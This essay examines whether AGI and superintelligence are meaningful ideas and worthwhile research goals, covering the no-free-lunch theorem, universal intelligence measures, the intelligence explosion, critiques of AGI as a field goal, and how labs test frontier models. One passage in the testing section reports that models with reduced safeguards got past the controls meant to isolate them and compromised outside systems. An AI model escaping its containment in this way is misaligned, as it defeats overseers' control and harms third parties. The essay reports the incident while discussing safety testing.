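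LeCun's forecast is also less sceptical than "complete BS" suggests. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't, though they don't define "useful". Most people would call such a machine a superintelligence, so LeCun objects mainly to the word "general". His chess example also counts against Kelly, who asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum, because a $30 gadget shows that it is not, at least in chess.

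### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. It implies that no learning method does better than any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. If so, a learner that excels at everything cannot exist.

To see why, suppose three points each have a label, 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. There are eight labellings, from 000 to 111. Whichever two labels the learner sees, exactly two labellings fit them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four possible pairs, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly four of the eight labellings.

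That result depends on all eight labellings being equally likely. Suppose instead that the two constant labellings, 000 and 111, have probability 1/4 each and the other six have probability 1/12 each. A learner repeats the label if both labels agree and otherwise guesses 0.

| Labels seen | Guess | Right if the labelling is | Chance if all are equally likely | Chance if constant labellings are likelier |
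|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 010 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 100 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| **Total** | | | **1/2** | **2/3** |

The rule is now right two times in three, while a learner who guessed the opposite label whenever the first two agreed would be right only one time in three. So one way of learning can be better than another when some patterns are more common than others.

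In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) object that weighting all problems equally means assuming that nothing can be learned from the past. On that assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue. They prove that a learner can do better than chance if simpler problems are more likely than complex ones, although they call this first result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

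How far a general learner can succeed therefore depends partly on what the world is like. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the world suits such learners. Almost all possible datasets are patternless, like a long series of coin tosses, and a computer cannot compress them, but real datasets compress well. To test whether different fields share the same kind of simplicity, the researchers turned tables of data on flight delays, advertising clicks and other subjects into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. The researchers also cite the transformer, a single network design that has taken over tasks in language and vision that once needed separate methods.

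Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard learning algorithms still need a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the problem, as well as data, and can be justified only relative to that model. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that a learner gains on some problems by giving up others, but it can give up the patternless ones, which nobody wants solved. The theorem rules out a machine that excels at every logically possible problem, but not one that excels at all the problems people care about.

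Goldfeder and colleagues also make a practical argument that does not depend on the theorem. A system with limited capacity can get worse at one task by learning another, which engineers call negative transfer. They therefore expect an AI that handles both protein folding and laundry to be worse at protein folding than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. They acknowledge that some large models already work this way, sending different queries to different parts of the network. This is a large concession, because it means a general machine could be a well-organised collection of specialists. Kelly describes the human mind in much the same way.

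### A score across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had answered the no-free-lunch objection years earlier in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

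K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The formula weights each environment by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of complexity. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum (Σ) of its weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps total rewards within the limit.

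If there were only two environments, one of 2 bits and one of 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earned a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 0.2. An agent that earned the maximum reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one would score only about 0.03.

This weighting answers the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies only if all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter could not have counted them equally anyway, since there are infinitely many. They justify their preference for simplicity by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the correct continuation of the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

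The formula provides the single scale that Kelly thought did not exist, but it relies on disputable choices. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for measuring it. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the weighting makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so nobody can work out any agent's true score.

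A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or formally, the "reference machine". Switching languages changes the complexity of everything by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable languages. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a suitably chosen language can bring the score of any agent that a computer could run arbitrarily close to the maximum. Another choice can bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to behave optimally, arbitrarily close to the minimum. In one of their constructions, the language gives a huge weight to an environment where any departure from some arbitrary routine leads to zero reward forever. They conclude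 that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Such languages are contrived, and no sensible person would pick one to measure intelligence, but Leike and Hutter saw no accepted way to determine which language is the natural one. The ten-domain definition of AGI raised a similar difficulty, because its makers had to decide how much speed or memory should count. People can build a single scale of intelligence, but no one has yet shown that theirs is the right one.

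### Learning efficiently

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. He recalls that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of human reasoning. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers had learned little beyond how to build a chess machine. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game *Dota 2*, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to defeat it.

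Chollet argues that a developer can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on record. With enough recorded situations, such a table could play any video game, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything unlike its records.

He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had seen before. Suppose two systems with the same initial knowledge learn a new game to the same standard, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand. The faster learner is more intelligent by this measure.

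Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would count a gigantic table of prepared answers as intelligent if it could succeed in a huge range of environments, and they consider limits on computing resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of the definition. Still, the two approaches are closer than this suggests. Legg and Hutter's formula counts rewards while the agent is still learning, so an agent that learns from little experience gets a higher score. The formula does not account for how much computation the agent uses.

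Chollet measures generality by degree, which suits a finite creature better than LeCun's all-or-nothing test. He accepts that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" and wants to measure machines against people on tasks that matter to people. Choosing those tasks is difficult in practice. Chollet tests his idea with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising, but Aguilera Briones warns that they may measure only a talent for one class of puzzle.

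### The intelligence explosion

A machine could match people at everything and then stop improving, so superintelligence needs a separate argument. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

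The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in 2010. He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, which will lead to AI more intelligent than people and then to AI far more intelligent than people, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. The last step depends on each increase in intelligence bringing at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also noted that the argument does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, only on some ability that helps a machine build successors with more of the same ability, and on other abilities that tend to improve along with it. Kelly's point about many dimensions therefore does not refute the argument, but it does raise the question of whether the other abilities would keep up.

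Whether self-improving machines would produce an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly further improvement gets harder. Suppose a machine takes one year to design a successor twice as good at design. If every doubling is equally hard, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and in theory infinitely many fit into two years. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and every doubling takes a year. If each is three times as hard, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27, so progress slows down although the machines keep getting better.

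Chollet argued in 2017 that improving intelligence becomes harder too quickly for self-improving AI to cause an intelligence explosion. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, but it has needed exponentially more people and money to keep up roughly steady progress. He also thinks that much of what people call intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions, and that a better brain alone would not produce the gains a whole civilisation can. The philosopher David Thorstad also argues that returns diminish, citing economists' finding that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to reach human level by 2029, told Kelly that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing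 and software.

Thorstad's other main objection is that growth stops at the tightest bottleneck. Faster thinking does not help much if researchers are waiting for chips, electricity or the results of an experiment. Kelly makes this point about medicine, arguing that no amount of thinking about existing papers would reveal how cells age without new experiments.

*Superintelligence is a free lunch*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, recounts a weaker objection from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He observed that people with an IQ of 160 have never found a way to raise someone else's IQ from 70 to 100, so it is unclear why an intelligent machine should be able to make a more intelligent one. But researchers can rewrite software, unlike a brain, and they have been making AI systems more capable for years.

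### The evidence of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of AI's progress. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. The paper proved that some do not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

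In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of a basic logic problem. Many other results in computer science relied on this assumption. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input.

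These results defeat several versions of the objection. Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence might be the maximum is no longer plausible for mathematical research. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the evidence suggested deep-learning models were like his lookup table, able to handle only situations close to their training data. He left open the possibility that later systems would do better, and they have, since no table of known answers contains the solution to an open problem. The results also count against the idea that breadth must reduce depth. Claude, a family of general-purpose models that also write software and answer everyday questions, has solved problems in two separate fields that specialists had been unable to solve.

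But machines have an advantage in programming and mathematics. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains that a computer can check programs and proofs, so a model that writes them can be set up to rate its own work. For most other questions, people have to judge the answers, and there are too many possible questions to cover. When a question falls outside the training, he says, a system that "appeared amazingly smart suddenly looks totally stupid".

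Voters encountered some of these errors before the US elections in November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit that ran the test got comparable results on the web. Questions about where and when to vote require current local facts rather than deep reasoning, and a careful person who looked up those facts would usually get them right.

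The comparison is limited because the public chatbots in the test were not the internal models that produced the proofs. The test also showed only that the chatbots often failed to give correct answers, not that they were unable to find them. Still, such errors fit the picture of a "strange" intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. The proofs show that models can produce breakthroughs, but not that they can learn from experience.

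Kelly's most modest claim has held up well. Saying that AI is "smarter than humans" means little unless the speaker says at what, because a system can surpass every mathematician and still be worse than a town clerk at directing people to a polling station. This does not make superintelligence impossible or meaningless, but people would have to establish it one ability at a time, and a spectacular result in one field is weak evidence about the others.

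Evidence on the intelligence explosion is thinner. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. This evidence is enough to dispel Chiang's doubt that intelligent machines could help make more intelligent ones, and the speed of the increase favours Good's view.

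Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a project. If AI did 26% of a 100-day project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would still take 74 days. If AI did 90% instantly, the project would take ten days, and making the AI faster could not shorten it further until somebody automated the remaining tenth. AI companies may well automate that too, but their experiments would still have to wait for chips and electricity.

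Anthropic's figure also doesn't show whether the difficulty of each improvement is growing faster than the machines' abilities, which is what Good and Thorstad disagree about. If a laboratory handed over all its research to AI, progress could speed up, stay steady or slow down. To find out which, researchers would have to track how much AI improves for a given amount of research effort and computing power, as well as who does the work.

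## Is AGI a sound goal for research and engineering?

AGI may be a poor goal even if people can build it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that aiming at AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole field. The paper's sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, Eryk Salvaggio, and researchers from Google and several universities. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. They do not argue that AGI is impossible, and they decline to define it.

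### Six traps

One trap is the *illusion of consensus* that Mitchell warned of. One researcher working toward AGI may want a robot that learns like a child, and another may want a program that does office work. Unless they spell out these goals, they never have to argue about which one deserves funding. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast this with research on algorithmic fairness, where it is now widely understood that people hold incompatible mathematical definitions of fairness because they have different values. They exempt Morris and colleagues at DeepMind from the criticism because that group openly discussed how definitions of AGI differ.

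*Supercharging bad science* concerns experiments. Nobody can refute a claim about a vague idea, because almost any result can count in its favour. In 2022, for example, Fei and colleagues presented a model's ability to link particular objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The critics object that researchers who make such claims use everyday words for human abilities without checking that the model has those abilities. They add that many machine-learning researchers try things to see what works, then write up the results as if they had been testing a prediction. With a goal as vague as AGI, researchers can decide afterwards that whatever they found was a step toward it.

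Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they present a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a formula that adds up an agent's rewards across all environments. It does not account for what the rewards are for, so an agent that excels at defrauding pensioners could score as well as one that excels at nursing them. A lab that adopted the score as its goal would be deciding that this difference does not matter in what it builds, though ignoring it may be reasonable in a theory of intelligence.

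In a *goal lottery*, luck or money determines what a field pursues, regardless of the goal's merit. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the AI industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see similar forces behind definitions of AGI based on economic value, and behind the race for top scores on popular tests. But their history also gives AGI's defenders some support, because AGI was a disreputable goal in the early 2000s and the people who pursued it anyway added to the field's variety.

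*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the repair work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. Developers who expect a system to do everything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how well it must work. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to performance that surprises people, and criticizes most researchers for not saying which they mean. One result is the "holistic" test of a model's overall ability, which is often a collection of unrelated tests that do not always match what users need.

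*Normalized exclusion* means leaving out people whose knowledge would have improved the product. The critics cite image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault they say persisted more than eight years after it came to light in 2015. They think AGI makes exclusion worse because a machine that is supposedly expert in everything makes doctors and teachers seem dispensable as advisers, and because the current way of pursuing AGI takes more computing power than even the top universities have.

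All six problems exist outside AGI research, as the paper acknowledges. The faulty image software was not an attempt at AGI, and expert systems were the opposite of one. The argument therefore depends on the claim that talk of AGI makes these problems worse. The critics offer plausible mechanisms for this but no comparison. A study could compare similar samples of papers that do and do not invoke AGI, checking how often each group defined its terms and how often other researchers could reproduce the results. Without such a study, the claim is most convincing for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, where the word itself causes the harm. It is least convincing for exclusion, since the price of computing would shut out universities whatever the labs called their goal.

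### Three recommendations and a reply

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals very specifically. A goal such as "help nurses in small clinics to detect blood poisoning an hour sooner" specifies who should benefit and how to check whether they did. When a goal is vague, developers decide what it means as they build, and outsiders may believe that a system achieves something it does not.

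The critics also want the field to pursue many goals by many routes. This depends partly on funders, who could spread computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The critics accept that a single goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be in the climate crisis, but say that a research field should not start from that assumption. They also want users, people affected by the technology, experts in other subjects and the workers who label training data to help choose the goals. They argue for this mainly because they think a wider mix of people produces better ideas, which is a separate question from whether the public has a right to take part.

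The paper favors dropping AGI as a goal over defining it better, though it "cannot rule out" a version of AGI that avoids the traps. It gives three reasons. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the word now carries so much hope and fear that a careful definition would not stop interested parties from using it to ask for money and power. Third, researchers chasing a technology tend to lose sight of the people it is meant to serve. If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings".

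The substitute goal of benefiting human beings has the faults the critics find in AGI. People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, and OpenAI already says that it is building AGI for everyone's benefit. The critics can answer that established methods exist for testing whether a tool helps a particular group, such as patients. But those methods work only after somebody has broken the broad goal into specific ones, and researchers can do that with AGI too, as Burnell and colleagues did when they proposed separate tests for ten mental faculties. The critics' second reason for dropping AGI, about hype, is better. When Brockman announced an "AGI era", researchers had spent years carefully defining AGI, and he did not use any of their definitions.

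### Can anyone test a machine meant for everything?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds, independently of their better-known argument about the history of the idea. Jaiswal (2025) summarises both arguments in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. To work out which safety tests a product has to pass, engineers first need to know what it is for and the conditions in which people will use it. A system meant to do any task in any setting has no particular purpose and no normal operating conditions. Engineers therefore cannot design tests to establish "what systems should and should not be used for", and attempting to build such a system is inherently unsafe.

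*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an online essay, illustrates a similar argument with a metal rod. A manufacturer can rate a rod to carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. Anyone can test whether the rod meets that rating, and a builder who overloads it has clearly misused it. Language models have no comparable specification, so it is often unclear whether a bad result comes from a fault in the model or from misuse.

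A simple calculation shows why operating conditions matter. Suppose a developer puts 3,000 questions to a medical chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. If the questions are a random sample of what patients will ask, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. A chatbot that failed one time in 1,000 would get through all 3,000 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if lawyers start using the chatbot, the developer can't infer from the test how often it will fail them, because the sample didn't include their questions. The developer of a machine meant for everyone and everything has no list of questions to sample from.

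This is a sound argument against any lab that claims its general model is safe for whatever people may do with it. But it doesn't show that testing such a model is useless. Once people are using the model, the lab can test it on a sample of their requests, although those requests will keep changing and the first users will already have been exposed to the risk. Testers can also design tests around possible harms instead of an intended purpose.

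### What the labs do

Frontier labs mostly test for harms. They identify abilities that would make a model dangerous and set a level, called a capability threshold, at which they must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in nine companies' policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

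In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The testers could discover this ability without knowing what Astra was for, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as a result.

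But testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), written by specialists in the safety of critical systems, lists addressing the wrong risks as one of the main ways such work could fail. Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a system, it clearly can do so, but if it fails, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or instructions.

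The tests can be dangerous too. OpenAI recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during its internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argued in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. This differs from the problem Gebru and Torres describe, because a system with a clear purpose could still be too dangerous to test.

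Labs also restrict general models after building them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping a new model in a sealed-off computing environment, testing and monitoring it closely when staff begin to use it, and adding further safeguards against misuse when the public does. These limits supply some of the missing operating conditions. However, a list of forbidden uses permits every other use, and most of those remain untested.

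Another answer is to leave the general model as it is and test whatever people build with it. Jeffrey Snover (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that AI is a component and that engineers should make the whole system safe. A hospital that uses a general model to write up doctors' notes can state the purpose, test the software on a sample of real consultations and have doctors check every note. This works for the hospital, but companies also sell chatbots directly to the public as finished products for almost any purpose, and then nobody designs the rest of the system. Even the hospital would be better off if the model came with a rating, as the metal rod does.

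The labs' most ambitious idea is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The idea comes from aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aircraft safety cases is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

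A safety case can avoid Gebru and Torres's objection if its claim is narrow enough. "This model cannot get out of its sealed environment during this training run" specifies definite conditions, so people can test it without knowing what the model will eventually be used for. A case that the finished model was safe for the public would have to cover what the public might do with it, and the objection would apply again. OpenAI has therefore started where the objection is weakest. In November it also began letting four outside groups assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups may find flaws that the company missed or preferred not to see, but they cannot make up for the lack of defined operating conditions.

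### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed the field for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

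Asked about priorities, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred. On a separate question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Van der Weij, who highlighted both figures on the forum LessWrong, noted that the report interpreted the first as a sign that researchers had no consensus on AGI as the main goal.

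The figures may represent fewer people than the total number of respondents. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and AAAI reports that slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, that would be between about 150 and 260 people. Those who chose to answer may also have had the strongest views.

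The question about priorities was also odd, because its two options do not exclude each other. A researcher at a frontier lab could say that the lab pursues AGI directly while keeping the risks acceptable, so the 77% were not necessarily against AGI. Still, the result supports the critics' point about the illusion of consensus, since most respondents did not treat AGI as the field's overriding goal.

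Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, told IBM at the time that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks" (quoted in *Beyond big models*), but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have put that judgement out of date. Whether the 76% were wrong about scaling depends partly on what counts as AGI and partly on what counts as scaling. TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to existing models, but "current approaches" is broader than that. Labs have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, a method that was already in use in early 2025 and of which the AAAI report cites an example. If that method counts as a current approach, most respondents underestimated how far scaling would go, even if it has not yet produced AGI.

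### The case for aiming at AGI

Defenders of the goal can point out that broad models have overtaken many specialised ones. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced a large language model trained partly on its own archive of financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, soon did better on several standard tests of financial language and calculation. Smaller models trained for a single task still scored higher on some. Broad models have also overtaken specialised ones in translation, programming and summarising, for which developers once needed separate systems.

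Much of what a model learns from one subject, such as grammar, arithmetic or how to follow an argument, helps with others. A company can also spread the cost of one enormous training run over millions of customers, while the maker of a specialised model has to recover its costs from a few. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that learning one task can make a system worse at another, but in language and mathematics the benefits of breadth have so far mostly outweighed this harm.

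A distant goal that no one can yet define can also organise a field. The Dartmouth proposal included no test for the abilities it aimed at, but gave several generations of researchers a shared programme. Specific goals tend to favour work that will produce results soon. A funder in 2010 who wanted only measurable benefits for a known group of users would probably not have backed DeepMind, which had no product and an unfashionable aim.

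Finally, work toward AGI has produced results that are valuable whether or not anyone reaches it. Examples include the proofs of 2026 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

AlphaFold also shows why this defence is incomplete. Its makers belonged to a lab that was pursuing AGI, but they built a system for one task, with a clear measure of success and an international contest to enter. Critics can therefore cite it as evidence for specific goals. The proofs are better evidence for breadth, because they came from general-purpose models. Even so, a lab could build a broad model because broad models are useful, test it on a published list of tasks and never mention AGI. The success of general systems is a strong reason to keep building them, but a much weaker reason for a whole field to aim for a machine that can do everything. To defend AGI as the goal, supporters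 must show that it attracted people and money that a more modest aim would not have. That is likely true of DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders said they started the labs to pursue AGI, but it is harder to argue today because general models now earn money.

### What the critics would fund instead

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru also recommended investing in small local organisations that do not depend on multinational companies. In The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?*, she says technology companies can't have "one model for everything", and asks whether people would want it if it were possible.

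The SAT solver is a working example of a well-scoped system. Given a set of yes-or-no conditions, the program either finds a way to satisfy them all or proves that there is none. Suppose a chip designer wants to know whether a faster circuit always gives the same output as the old one. If the circuit has 64 inputs, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to try. The designer instead gives the solver a description of both circuits and the condition that their outputs differ. If the solver proves that no inputs satisfy this condition, the circuits always agree. AAAI reports that engineers use such solvers and related tools to verify hardware and software, check the safety of communications protocols and design new proteins. It also describes this kind of formal reasoning as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI, which fits the critics' account of a goal lottery.

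SAT solvers show that a system with a precise specification can give guarantees that no chatbot offers. Their success is not evidence that this approach would work for teaching a child or comforting a patient, because nobody can express those tasks as yes-or-no conditions. The guarantee also covers only what the designer specified. For example, if a solver is used to check that a new circuit behaves the same as an old one, a new circuit that reproduces the old one's fault will pass.

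The example also complicates Gebru and Torres's argument, because a SAT solver isn't narrow in every sense. It works on any problem someone can express in its language, whether about chips or proteins, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list accepting a general language for stating problems as one of eight kinds of generality. Engineers can trust the solver across these uses because they know exactly what a correct answer is. Checkability therefore matters more to safety than a single stated purpose does. General models can share this advantage where a separate program can check their work, as proof checkers did for the mathematical results of 2026.

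The best-known example of a community-run system is the speech recognition software built by Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and in ten days some 2,500 people contributed about 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to train software that transcribes the Māori language, which helps it make decades of archived broadcasts searchable. It keeps control of the recordings and licenses their use on terms meant to ensure that Māori benefit.

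Te Hiku's work shows that a small organisation can build a useful system for a language that large companies had neglected, and that people will give data to an institution they trust. But OpenAI's general speech model, Whisper, released in 2022, also transcribes Māori, and a company with far more computing power may eventually do it more accurately. One project also doesn't show that communities could build AI for tasks that need vast amounts of data, such as writing software. Te Hiku has relied on methods and tools that larger organisations developed, so a world that funded only projects like it might have had less to build them with. Even if Whisper became more accurate, it would not fully replace Te Hiku's system, because Māori speakers have no say in how OpenAI uses recordings of their language.

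## Would more intelligence solve social problems?

Many supporters of AGI want it mainly for what it might do about disease, poverty and climate change. Critics who call this solutionism reply that such problems are largely political, so a more intelligent machine would not solve them.

### Solutionism and "A.G.I.-ism"

Evgeny Morozov described solutionism in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), in a passage reprinted by Policy Options. Solutionists, he wrote, recast complicated social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He criticised them for assuming they knew what the problem was, as well as for turning to engineering to solve it. In his view, they try to remove inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity, although these are "often virtues in disguise"; a secret ballot, for example, is opaque on purpose.

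One of Morozov's examples was online university courses, in which hundreds of thousands of students marked one another's work. Such courses can pass on facts cheaply, but Morozov believed they left out most of what education involves if it means learning to think critically. He accepted that both kinds of teaching could coexist, but expected administrators to choose whichever produced more graduates per dollar. A quick fix can therefore do harm even when it works, by weakening support for a more demanding reform. Morozov denied that he was advocating inaction, and agreed that climate change and obesity were urgent.

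In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Morozov (2023) gave the name "A.G.I.-ism" to the belief that AGI is inevitable and, if made safe, good for everyone. He considers it an offshoot of neoliberalism, the programme of privatisation, deregulation and free trade, and thinks it shares three of neoliberalism's biases.

The *market bias* is the assumption that private companies do things better than public bodies. Uber offered cities cheap rides at its investors' expense, then raised its prices, which hurt people who had come to rely on it instead of buses and trains. Morozov expects AGI companies to do the same to hospitals and welfare offices. The *adaptation bias* is a preference for helping people cope with a bad situation over changing it. In 2017 a technology venture offered Chicago subway riders rewards for avoiding rush hour, which did nothing about the line's underfunding.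 The *efficiency bias* puts measurable output above other purposes. A university may keep teaching Renaissance history to a handful of students because it values the subject, but that reason rarely appears in its annual report. Morozov fears that a machine asked to "fix" the university would take only the low enrollment into account.

The market bias concerns who owns the technology and on what terms, both of which can change. The economist Dean Baker replied that a government paying for vaccine research could write a contract that let researchers share their knowledge with anyone. He argued that such a contract would be as capitalist as the one the United States signed with Moderna but would create less inequality. The adaptation argument is also limited, because a commuter who avoids the crowds today can still vote for a better line.

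Later developments have weakened Morozov's version of the efficiency argument the most. He believed that systems like ChatGPT learn only the surface patterns in their data, which is hard to maintain now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. A capable model could work out, or be told, why a university teaches unpopular subjects. But an administrator who wanted to cut those subjects could still ask the model to plan the cuts.

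### The promises

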